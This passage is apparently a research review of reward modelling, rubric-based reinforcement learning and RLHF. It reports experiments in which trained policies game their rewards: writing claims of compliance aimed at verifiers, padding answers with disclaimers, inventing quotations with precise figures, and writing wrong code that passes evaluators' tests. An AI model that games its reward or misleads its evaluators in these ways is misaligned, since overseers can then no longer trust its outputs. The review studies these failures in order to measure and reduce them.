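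R-Align gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and another model accepts the explanation. In a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 29.2%, while training on verdicts alone increased it to 46.9%. The policy then averaged 61.7 across eight tests with R-Align and 59.4 with verdicts alone. In a smaller model, training on verdicts alone left spurious correctness almost unchanged, so such training doesn't always make explanations worse.

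Most of the reference explanations came from a model, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than from people. For HelpSteer3, it combined several annotators' comments. For datasets with no comments, it took the verdict and wrote an explanation for it. Writing explanations this way could hide a bias instead of correcting it. If a rater picked the confident answer about summer because of its tone, Gemini could still write a sensible-sounding explanation based on the answer's exact figures. R-Align would then train the reward model to look for exact figures.

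Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether explanations matched the references, and Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against human annotators. In the benchmark results, Gemini's own explanations had the lowest rate of spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%, which is unsurprising because it had written the references. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict can have several valid explanations, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models from other developers also matched the references closely. However, strong models could also agree because they overlook the same things.

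### Are the stated reasons the right ones?

Training on human reasons assumes that the reasons people write down are the ones that ought to decide the verdict. The advertising example shows that this can be uncertain. The user asked for ads "for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress". The annotator took "Tips" to be the name of a product and faulted the first answer for leaving it out. But the user may have wanted to advertise the advice to play your game in advance. In that case, the first answer did what the user asked, the second did not, and o3 received credit for repeating the annotator's misreading.

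Preparing the data can also make human reasons look better than they were. GPT-5 kept concrete reasons and dropped general impressions, such as "this answer reads better." If a rater chose by tone, said so, and then added three specific points, only those points would remain. They might all be true without having influenced the choice, as with the students who found reasons for disliking a poster.

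Human annotators also disagree with each other. For the creative writing test, Wang and colleagues collected 350 examples with three annotators each and kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed. They see a rationale consistency of 0.4 as leaving much room for improvement. How much room there is depends on how often two experts would give the same reasons, since a model can hardly be expected to match one expert better than another expert does.

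The scoring can even penalize a model for pointing out something the annotator missed. In the calculation above, placing an unmatched reason first lowered the reward from 0.42 to 0.29, even though that reason might identify the most serious error in the answer. A reward model trained this way learns to list points that annotators usually mention before points they usually overlook.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, avoid reference explanations for this reason. They point out that an explanation can differ from the reference and be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, DECERT, gives each explanation three scores between 0 and 1:

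- soundness, which is whether the answers support its claims and each conclusion follows from the claims before it
- coverage, which is whether it deals with the important differences, as listed by a language model that hasn't seen the explanation or its verdict
- decision support, which is whether the verdict follows from the points that held up

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An explanation with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas the average would be 0.63. A sound and thorough explanation can't make up for a verdict that doesn't follow from it. The researchers sample eight judgments of each pair, and they can train the model to prefer the best explanation to the worst even when all eight verdicts are correct.

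Although it used no human explanations in training, DECERT raised the match with human reasons from 0.206 to 0.262. This modestly supports the assumption behind the other two methods, since it suggests that valid reasons and human reasons overlap. DECERT also reduced position bias, which the training had not targeted. When the two answers swapped places, an 8-billion-parameter model kept its verdict in 67.9% of cases before training and 81.4% afterwards.

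These results can't show which of the three methods is best, because test conditions differ between the papers. One existing reward model scores 85.7% on RM-Bench in Wang and colleagues' results but 69.8% in Sun and colleagues'. DECERT also relies on language models to list the important differences and check the claims, so any biases in those models can replace the annotators' biases in training.

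All three methods judge what the model writes, which may not be what determined its verdict. A reward model could learn to discuss facts while still favoring the assertive answer, just as a rater can. Sun and colleagues tested whether the model's explanation depends on the evidence by changing an important point in an answer. After training, the model updated its explanation in 93.4% of cases, compared with 87.2% before. This shows that the explanation does depend on the evidence, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how the model reaches its verdict.

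Testing the verdicts themselves would be more direct. Researchers could train two reward models on the same pairs, one with the annotators' reasons and one without, and have both score the rewritten answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used. If reasons remove surface biases, the model trained with them should favor jargon, length and vagueness less than the other model does. If reasons relocate the biases, it should more strongly favor something that annotators like to mention, such as exact figures.

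## Replacing one verdict with a checklist of criteria

Raters who give reasons can still choose an answer first and justify the choice afterwards. With a rubric, someone decides what a good answer must contain before the verifier checks any answer against those criteria.

### From criteria to a reward

A criterion's weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verifier's yes-or-no decisions into a reward between 0 and 1:

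R = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / (weight of all criteria)

The formula counts a fault's weight as a positive number, which an answer earns by avoiding the fault. Suppose the rubric for the question about summer gives 5 points for naming the tilt of Earth's axis, 3 for explaining why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and −4 for blaming distance from the Sun. The hedged answer names the tilt and avoids the fault but omits the hemispheres, so it gets (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. The confident answer gets 0. Its tone and exact figures earn nothing because no criterion mentions them.

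Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list interpretability and control among the main attractions of checklists. Developers can see why an answer received its score and choose what to reward. A checklist might also limit the halo effect. Verifiers often grade the whole list in one pass, which still allows a halo effect, but this seems to do little harm. When Mahmoud and colleagues had models grade medical criteria one at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

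Much depends on who writes the criteria. Physicians wrote those in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while language models generated those in RubricHub, a large dataset used for training in several of the experiments below. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. It has 16 criteria. One requires a brief, direct statement of the age range. Others require two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each, a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a numbered list of three or more anatomical factors. These criteria reward surface cues directly, so even a perfect verifier would reward them.

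### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with RubricHub rubrics. They trained it twice in each field, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, regraded the answers. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

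To see what training was teaching the policy, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the verifier had rejected at the previous check but now accepted, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the verifier newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
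|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine with the weak verifier.

The answers eventually got worse, which a shortage of real improvements would not explain. Such a shortage could raise the rate by itself, because mistakes would make up more of the answers the verifier newly accepted. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, the same policy went from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong verifier finished at 0.316.

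The reference judges are models, not human experts, and there is little evidence that they judge better than the strong verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel of reference judges and both verifiers with experts' pass or fail labels on 100 medical and 100 science questions, using a score out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong verifier about 80 and the weak one about 75. The answers in this comparison came from older models that had not been trained against a verifier, and so had not been rewarded for tricking one. If a cue misleads both the panel and the strong verifier, the exploitation rate will not reflect it.

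The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- accepting part of a compound requirement (36.0%), such as an answer that names the tilt when the criterion also asks for its effect on the length of the day
- treating something unstated as stated (34.6%), such as inferring the tilt from a remark about the height of the Sun
- matching too loosely (29.4%), such as accepting any mention of Earth's axis

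The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also hardly changed during training. A better verifier therefore seems to shrink the problem without relocating it. But this holds only for the logical form of the errors, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave all content out of its description of each mistake. Verifiers could have switched from relying on headings to relying on technical vocabulary without changing these proportions.

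### Credit without content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly what verifiers respond to. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the verifier marked the criterion as met.

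To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied one criterion, leaving general remarks in place. As verifiers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. Deleting the required content rather than general remarks therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, in which case the real difference is larger.

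If general remarks can earn credit, a model may learn to write remarks aimed at the verifier. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports an example from a comparison of two ways to prepare a model for rubric-based training on science questions. In one, the model imitates answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric. In the other, called on-policy distillation, a teacher guides the model on answers the model itself wrote. After 600 steps of training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the imitating model's answers for remarks such as claims that the answer was correct or met the required length. When the same verifier regraded the flagged answers under instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The search flagged 1.7% of the answers from the model prepared with on-policy distillation, and its score barely changed.

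Claims of compliance are a surface cue that makes sense only with a checklist, so this is some of the best evidence that checklists can make a new cue influential. The starting point mattered too, since the second policy trained under the same kind of reward and rarely made such claims. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also found large differences between rewards. On a test of 541 instructions, an untrained model ended 10 answers with a summary or self-assessment. After training on one rubric-based reward, it ended 133 answers this way, and 56 of those endings claimed compliance. Another rubric-based reward produced only 17 such endings, one of which claimed compliance.

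### When the checklist leaves something out

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can check only the criteria on the list. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the three panel models compare the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the original model, both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a 1-to-7 scale.

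| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The strong verifier also cut the overall decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but the judges still preferred the original in both fields.

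The likely cause is that most of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria and found that these presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. Listing what an answer about pregnancy should mention is much easier than listing every false or irrelevant thing it might say. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

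Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Telling people to consult a doctor can be good advice, and the model earned points for adding it, but the judges rated its answers slightly less safe after training than before.

Weighted sums make the problem worse because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Suppose someone adds five criteria worth 2 points each to the rubric about summer: exact figures, a definition, headings, an everyday example and a closing summary. The hedged answer has none of these and now gets 9/22, or 0.41. If the confident answer were rewritten to include all five, it would get 10/22, or 0.45, while still blaming distance. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a related pattern within the rubric score, where scores on some qualities fell systematically as the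 total rose.

There are reasons for some caution about the rubric-free ratings. The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That describes the trained model's failing almost exactly, so the instructions may explain some of the preference for the original. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors rather than measuring the proportion of claims that were wrong. As answers to a given question met more presence criteria, they contained more claims and more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims stayed about the same. The trained model seems to have made more errors mainly by saying more, though a patient still has more false statements to deal with.

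These results suggest, but don't establish, that the checklist relocated bias by giving coverage and length more influence. Nobody trained a comparison policy on ordinary preference labels for the same questions, so we don't know whether tone or any other cue lost influence under the checklist. Ordinary reward models also tend to favor length, so the checklist may have failed to remove that bias or made it stronger.

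### Repairing the checklist

Fan and Yoon designed MetaRubric to stop verifiers from giving credit for content that an answer lacks. The verifier gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. The method also rewords loose criteria during training, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". To cover qualities the checklist leaves out, it can also halve the reward for an answer that is irrelevant, incoherent or padded.

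The method did well on PubMedQA, where the correct answers are known, so no verifier has to judge them. It raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models compared with GRPO, a standard training algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. But it beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, which could be chance because each setting had only one training run. Much of the gain over GRPO may therefore reflect how poorly plain GRPO did, which would make it weak evidence for the value of a better rubric.

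Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout keeps the criteria unchanged but ignores a random part of each list at every training step. With a fixed checklist, a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every question by opening each answer with a neat bulleted summary, and it is rewarded every time. With dropout, it earns that reward only when the criterion remains on the list. All answers to the same question are scored on the same shortened list, so their scores stay comparable. GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded answers to separate test questions. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy, in percent.

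| Field and training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full checklist | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full checklist | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout to step 600. Developers can't use the verifier's scores to decide when to stop, because those scores keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that doesn't require the panel. They give the policy the checklist, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the checklist. In all four of their runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

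The gain in medicine is also uncertain. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, Yang and colleagues report that dropping half the criteria raised the average from 23.2 to 26.2, their largest gain in that field. When they ran the same setup again, the average was 23.1. The 7-point gain in science at 8 billion parameters is harder to attribute to such variation. But dropping criteria can't add a missing penalty, since any half of a list that mostly rewards mentions will mostly reward mentions too. Claude also graded the answers against rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or rubric-free judges would prefer them.

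*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for finding a rubric's missing criteria before training starts. A language model writes a rubric and then tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For a question about the capital of France, such an answer might name Paris but place it in Asia. If a judging model confirms the defect, the method adds or sharpens a criterion so that the answer fails, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing the bad answers.

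Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also improved, though partly by writing more. A 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general instruction-following test judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 27.7% to 39.6%. After a statistical adjustment for length, it rose only from 28.9% to 33.6%, still the best adjusted result among the rubric methods tested. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the adjustment didn't change the gain. The method's weak point is its judging model, because the rubric won't cover defects the model misses, and false alarms can lead to bad criteria. A policy may also find tricks during training that the attacker never tried.

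No list of errors can cover them all, so *Eat Your Precision* (2026) scores all of an answer's content. A model breaks the answer into small units and judges whether each is necessary and factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the share of units that meet both criteria and the usual checklist score. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.9 on the checklist but has only 30% necessary and correct content would get 0.45. This removes the incentive to add unnecessary material, if the model can recognize it. However, deciding what is necessary requires some of the general judgment that the checklist was meant to replace.

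### Checklists written by experts

Most of these experiments trained policies on rubrics written by models, and humans may write better ones. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites an accuracy gap of roughly 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applies both. But the verifier can still make mistakes when experts write the criteria. The stent example comes from the kind of medical conversation for which physicians write the rubric, and the verifier still gave credit for a question the model never asked.

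Physicians also write mostly about what an answer should include. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight goes to presence criteria and 22.5% to correctness and things to avoid, which is more balanced than RubricHub but still lopsided. When judges rated answers without a rubric, the policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the other medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects on HealthBench with its more balanced criteria. The balance of the criteria can't explain this difference, though, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's criteria and the judges used neither set.

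*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that searches for documents and writes answers from them. Its reward combined signals about the search with a rubric distilled from subject specialists. Two models from different families, judging without a rubric, both ranked every policy trained with the rubric above the one trained on search signals alone. The gains were small, and one measure of answer quality rose from 0.743 to 0.755. The rubric was also only part of the reward, and the search signals may have helped keep the policy from padding its answers.

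## What training on human approval does to careful evaluation

Most of the raters described so far judged answers that nobody had optimized to win their approval. But developers collect these judgments to train models on them, and a way of checking answers that catches most errors before training may catch far fewer afterwards. Wen and colleagues, who distinguished the oracle, human and proxy rewards, tested this by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. Their models had 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current systems. Still, few other experiments train a model on labels and then ask people to evaluate its answers.

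### Two tasks with known answers

The first task was reading comprehension. Each question in the QuALITY dataset covers a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), and several people with no time limit established the correct answer. The researchers kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice.

In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output.

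The evaluators were careful in most respects. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a practice round, they kept 35 and dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who just agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program. The programmers could write their own tests and run the code.

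Time was the main restriction. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and three minutes per reading question. Reading a whole passage in three minutes would require a speed of about 1,200 words a minute, so they had to skim or search for the relevant lines.

The researchers used three proxy rewards:

- The task-specific reward model for reading learned from about 8,500 verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which came from judges with no time limit.
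- The general reward model for reading learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own requests.
- The programming reward was a simple rule, because there were too few human verdicts to train a model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

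The programming rule approximated a hurried programmer's judgment reasonably well. Its correlation with a person's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between a person's verdict and the program's actual correctness.

### More approval for wrong answers

Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the rate could have changed simply because the model was getting different questions wrong.

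| Proxy reward | Rise in approval | Incorrect verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They also became more confident in their mistakes, marking more wrong arguments as correct with 100% confidence on the reading task and more wrong programs as correct with 75% confidence on the programming task.

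The scoring counts "unsure" as a rejection. Some of the rise may therefore come from evaluators who would have been unsure about the old argument but found the new one persuasive, rather than from evaluators who would have spotted the error in the old one.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after. On the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so the result doesn't depend on a few gullible people. But the evaluators were working so close to the time limit that these checks can't show what they would have caught with an extra hour.

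### Patient judges and casual voters

The task-specific reward came from people who took their time, and the general reward came from website visitors who could vote after a glance. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and 23.5 with the general reward, so the labelers' patience was not enough to make the increase smaller.

How carefully the patient judges could evaluate answers depended on what they were allowed to see. They took part in an experiment that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The researchers recruited and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. The "experts" were language models that could read the story. The judges were "non-experts" who could not read it and had to choose between two answers based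 on what the models told them.

In debate, two models argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. A program marked whether each quotation matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only those that did. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two options.

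In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but neither the story nor the aids the judges had used. If a judge accepted an argument because a verified quotation supported it, the label is sound, but a reward model that can't distinguish real quotations from invented ones can only learn that arguments with plausible quotations tend to win. The general reward model didn't receive the story during policy training either. Both reward models may therefore have scored arguments by how plausible they sounded, which would explain why the results were so similar.

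The comparison is only suggestive for other reasons too. The two reward models learned from different numbers of labels on different subjects, one from verdicts on single arguments and the other from comparisons. Nobody collected hurried verdicts on the arguments the patient judges saw. In both cases, the final evaluators had three minutes, so the experiment shows that a policy trained on patient people's verdicts can mislead hurried people, but not that it can mislead patient people who have the passage in front of them.

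To separate these effects, researchers would need to collect hurried and patient verdicts on the same arguments, train one policy on each set, and have both hurried and patient evaluators judge each policy. They would also need to include the passage in the input to both the reward model and the policy.

Khan and colleagues' results suggest that optimizing arguments for persuasiveness can lower a judge's accuracy even without a time limit. They had a model, called a consultant, write several arguments for its assigned answer, and kept the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. When they selected from more arguments, consultants assigned the wrong answer became relatively more convincing, and the accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo judge fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve the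 arguments for wrong ones.

In debates, by contrast, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the correct answer. This suggests that an equally persuasive reply, backed by quotations that a program had checked, protected the judge against a persuasive argument. The experiment varied persuasiveness only with language models as judges, though human judges also did badly when a consultant argued for the wrong answer.

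### What got past the evaluators

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to find out why people accepted more errors. Before RLHF, wrong arguments often had obvious flaws. A typical one might defend option A and then conclude that B was right, or quote an irrelevant line. After RLHF, arguments were more consistent and their causal errors were subtler. They also included more convincing evidence, which the model had sometimes invented.

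In one example, the question was whether redirecting money toward open-access journals would improve publications or bring publishers more funds. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would get more funds. The original model argued in general terms. The trained model invented quotations with precise figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and the evaluator commented that the statistics indicated the answer was correct.

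An evaluator can catch an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but other arguments used real quotations chosen to support the wrong answer. Searching for these confirms that they are in the passage, just as opening a real source can strengthen a rater's trust in a bad inference. The evaluator has to read enough of the passage to notice what the model left out in order to reject the argument.

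In programming, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but in the researchers' examples, wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model had never seen these tests, so what it learned from the two tests used in training carried over to similar ones. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because a program that fails only on very long lists, for example, will pass any number of tests with short lists.

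The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the problem's tests, while the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Evaluators could easily find the error in the original model's program because its structure was clear. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they relied on their own tests, and it passed all of them.

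The code may be hard to read for another reason. Chandna and colleagues found that the training setup limited programs to 384 tokens and cut off the problem description in about a third of cases. A length limit alone could push a policy toward dense code. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, so it isn't clear how much the limit mattered. The limit seems less likely to explain why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, since training rewarded programs only for passing two simple tests.

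These changes may not be relocation, because the evaluators may have relied on the same checks throughout, such as whether an argument is consistent and has evidence, and whether the code runs. The policy learned to pass those checks without being right, so passing them became a weaker sign of correctness, just as a confident tone does once a model uses it for every answer. Wen and colleagues didn't estimate how much each cue affected verdicts before and after training, so their examples can't show whether relocation occurred.

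### Training on the true reward

Perhaps any reinforcement learning makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. To check, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with the oracle reward, which rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every unit test. People then evaluated a random 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

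Correctness rose this time. The false positive rate increased much less than with the proxy rewards, so reinforcement learning alone can't account for the original result. But approval rose only slightly or even fell. A developer comparing the policies by approval might well have preferred the one trained on the proxy, even though the other was correct more often.

The programming result is clearer because the program is the whole answer. Evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness better. In the reading task, the reward depended only on which option the model chose, so nothing encouraged it to write better arguments. Evaluators found the arguments unconvincing and often answered "unsure", which counts as a rejection. This keeps the false positive rate low but also leads evaluators to reject correct answers. The reading control therefore shows only what happens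 when training doesn't reward the argument. We still don't know from it whether a model rewarded for both correctness and good arguments would mislead people.

### What changes when the model can read the story

The most serious criticism concerns the claim that RLHF raised approval without improving correctness. The reward model's input lacked the story, and Chandna and colleagues found that the policy received only the opening of each story, at most about 480 tokens. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened text contained enough information to answer the question, and in 86% to 88% of cases it didn't. Training can teach a policy little except how to defend a guess when the policy can't find the correct answer.

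When they repeated the training with the general reward model and roughly the original setup, the reward again rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The released pre-RLHF model already chose B in 88.5% of cases, so training had apparently taught the policy nothing about which option was right.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. To fit it in, they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and they also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They then kept the new model and prompts but removed the story from the reward model and shortened it again for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore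 came from access to the story. Either the newer model or the new prompts could have prevented the decline, but they didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

This undermines the claim about correctness. A policy can learn to be right from a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences if both can see the relevant evidence. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators don't see everything either. That is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, since someone with three minutes has to judge many arguments without having read the passage. It is a weaker reason to shorten the story for the policy, because developers would normally want a policy to have the documents it answers questions about. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't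 discuss the omission or mention that the stories were shortened.

The criticism bears less clearly on the claim that wrong answers became more convincing. Real people did accept them more often, but a normal setup might not produce the same effect. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward. Their improved policy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those errors people would catch.

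As a hypothetical example combining the two experiments, suppose the model's accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected setup, while the evaluators' false positive rate still rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would accept about 24 wrong ones before training (51 × 0.467) and about 20 afterwards (28 × 0.702). They would accept fewer errors overall but be much worse at catching any particular one. This would benefit someone who uses the model for everyday questions, but might not benefit someone who relies on human review to stop rare but serious errors.

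Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. But they argue that the original setup probably inflated the effect.

### Newer models and evaluators with more time

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested a related effect in two newer open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, whose accuracy did improve. They followed both models through successive stages of training. Raters judged whether an answer was correct, first without the model's explanation and then with it. A good explanation should help raters reject wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

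On grade-school mathematics problems, Tulu's accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points from the first training stage to the last. But its explanations became less useful for finding errors after direct preference optimization, the stage that trains on preferences between answers. When raters had accepted a wrong answer without an explanation, seeing the explanation corrected their verdict in 71.7% of cases before this stage and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training hid signs of error by making all explanations more fluent, but they didn't test the effect of fluency separately, so this is a guess.

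The wrong answers may also have changed. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are likely to be harder, and errors on hard questions are more difficult to spot. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions that the model got wrong both times. Zhu and colleagues partly addressed it by separately considering the errors that raters could catch without an explanation.

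The raters were small language models. On 40 competition problems, their judgments agreed moderately with those of 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test, at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped people who could work out the problem themselves.

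New information made errors easier to catch, but rewriting the explanations in a different style or adding honest statements of confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers had the explanation rewritten after a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which could expose a contradiction. For factual questions, they used an external fact check. Like the verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates, these methods gave raters something to check the answer against.

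None of these experiments varied how long people had to evaluate a trained policy's answers, and Wen and colleagues list the lack of variation in evaluators' ability as a limitation. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time people had for a different task, assessing sources with or without help from a language model. People with sufficient time were better at judging whether a source was relevant, whether it was trustworthy and what position it took.

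But among people with enough time, those who could use the language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without it. The researchers advise caution because the differences were modest. They suggest that people with constant access may have relied on the model instead of considering how credible the sources were. If so, a rater given plenty of time could spend it reading the model's argument rather than checking the evidence.

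*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) asked people whether a language model's answers to critical-thinking questions were correct, and found that they generally agreed with the model. The answers varied in length, but longer ones also took longer to read, so the study can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more reading time. A rater with no deadline may often face both at once, since a policy that writes longer arguments also takes up more of the time set aside for checking them.

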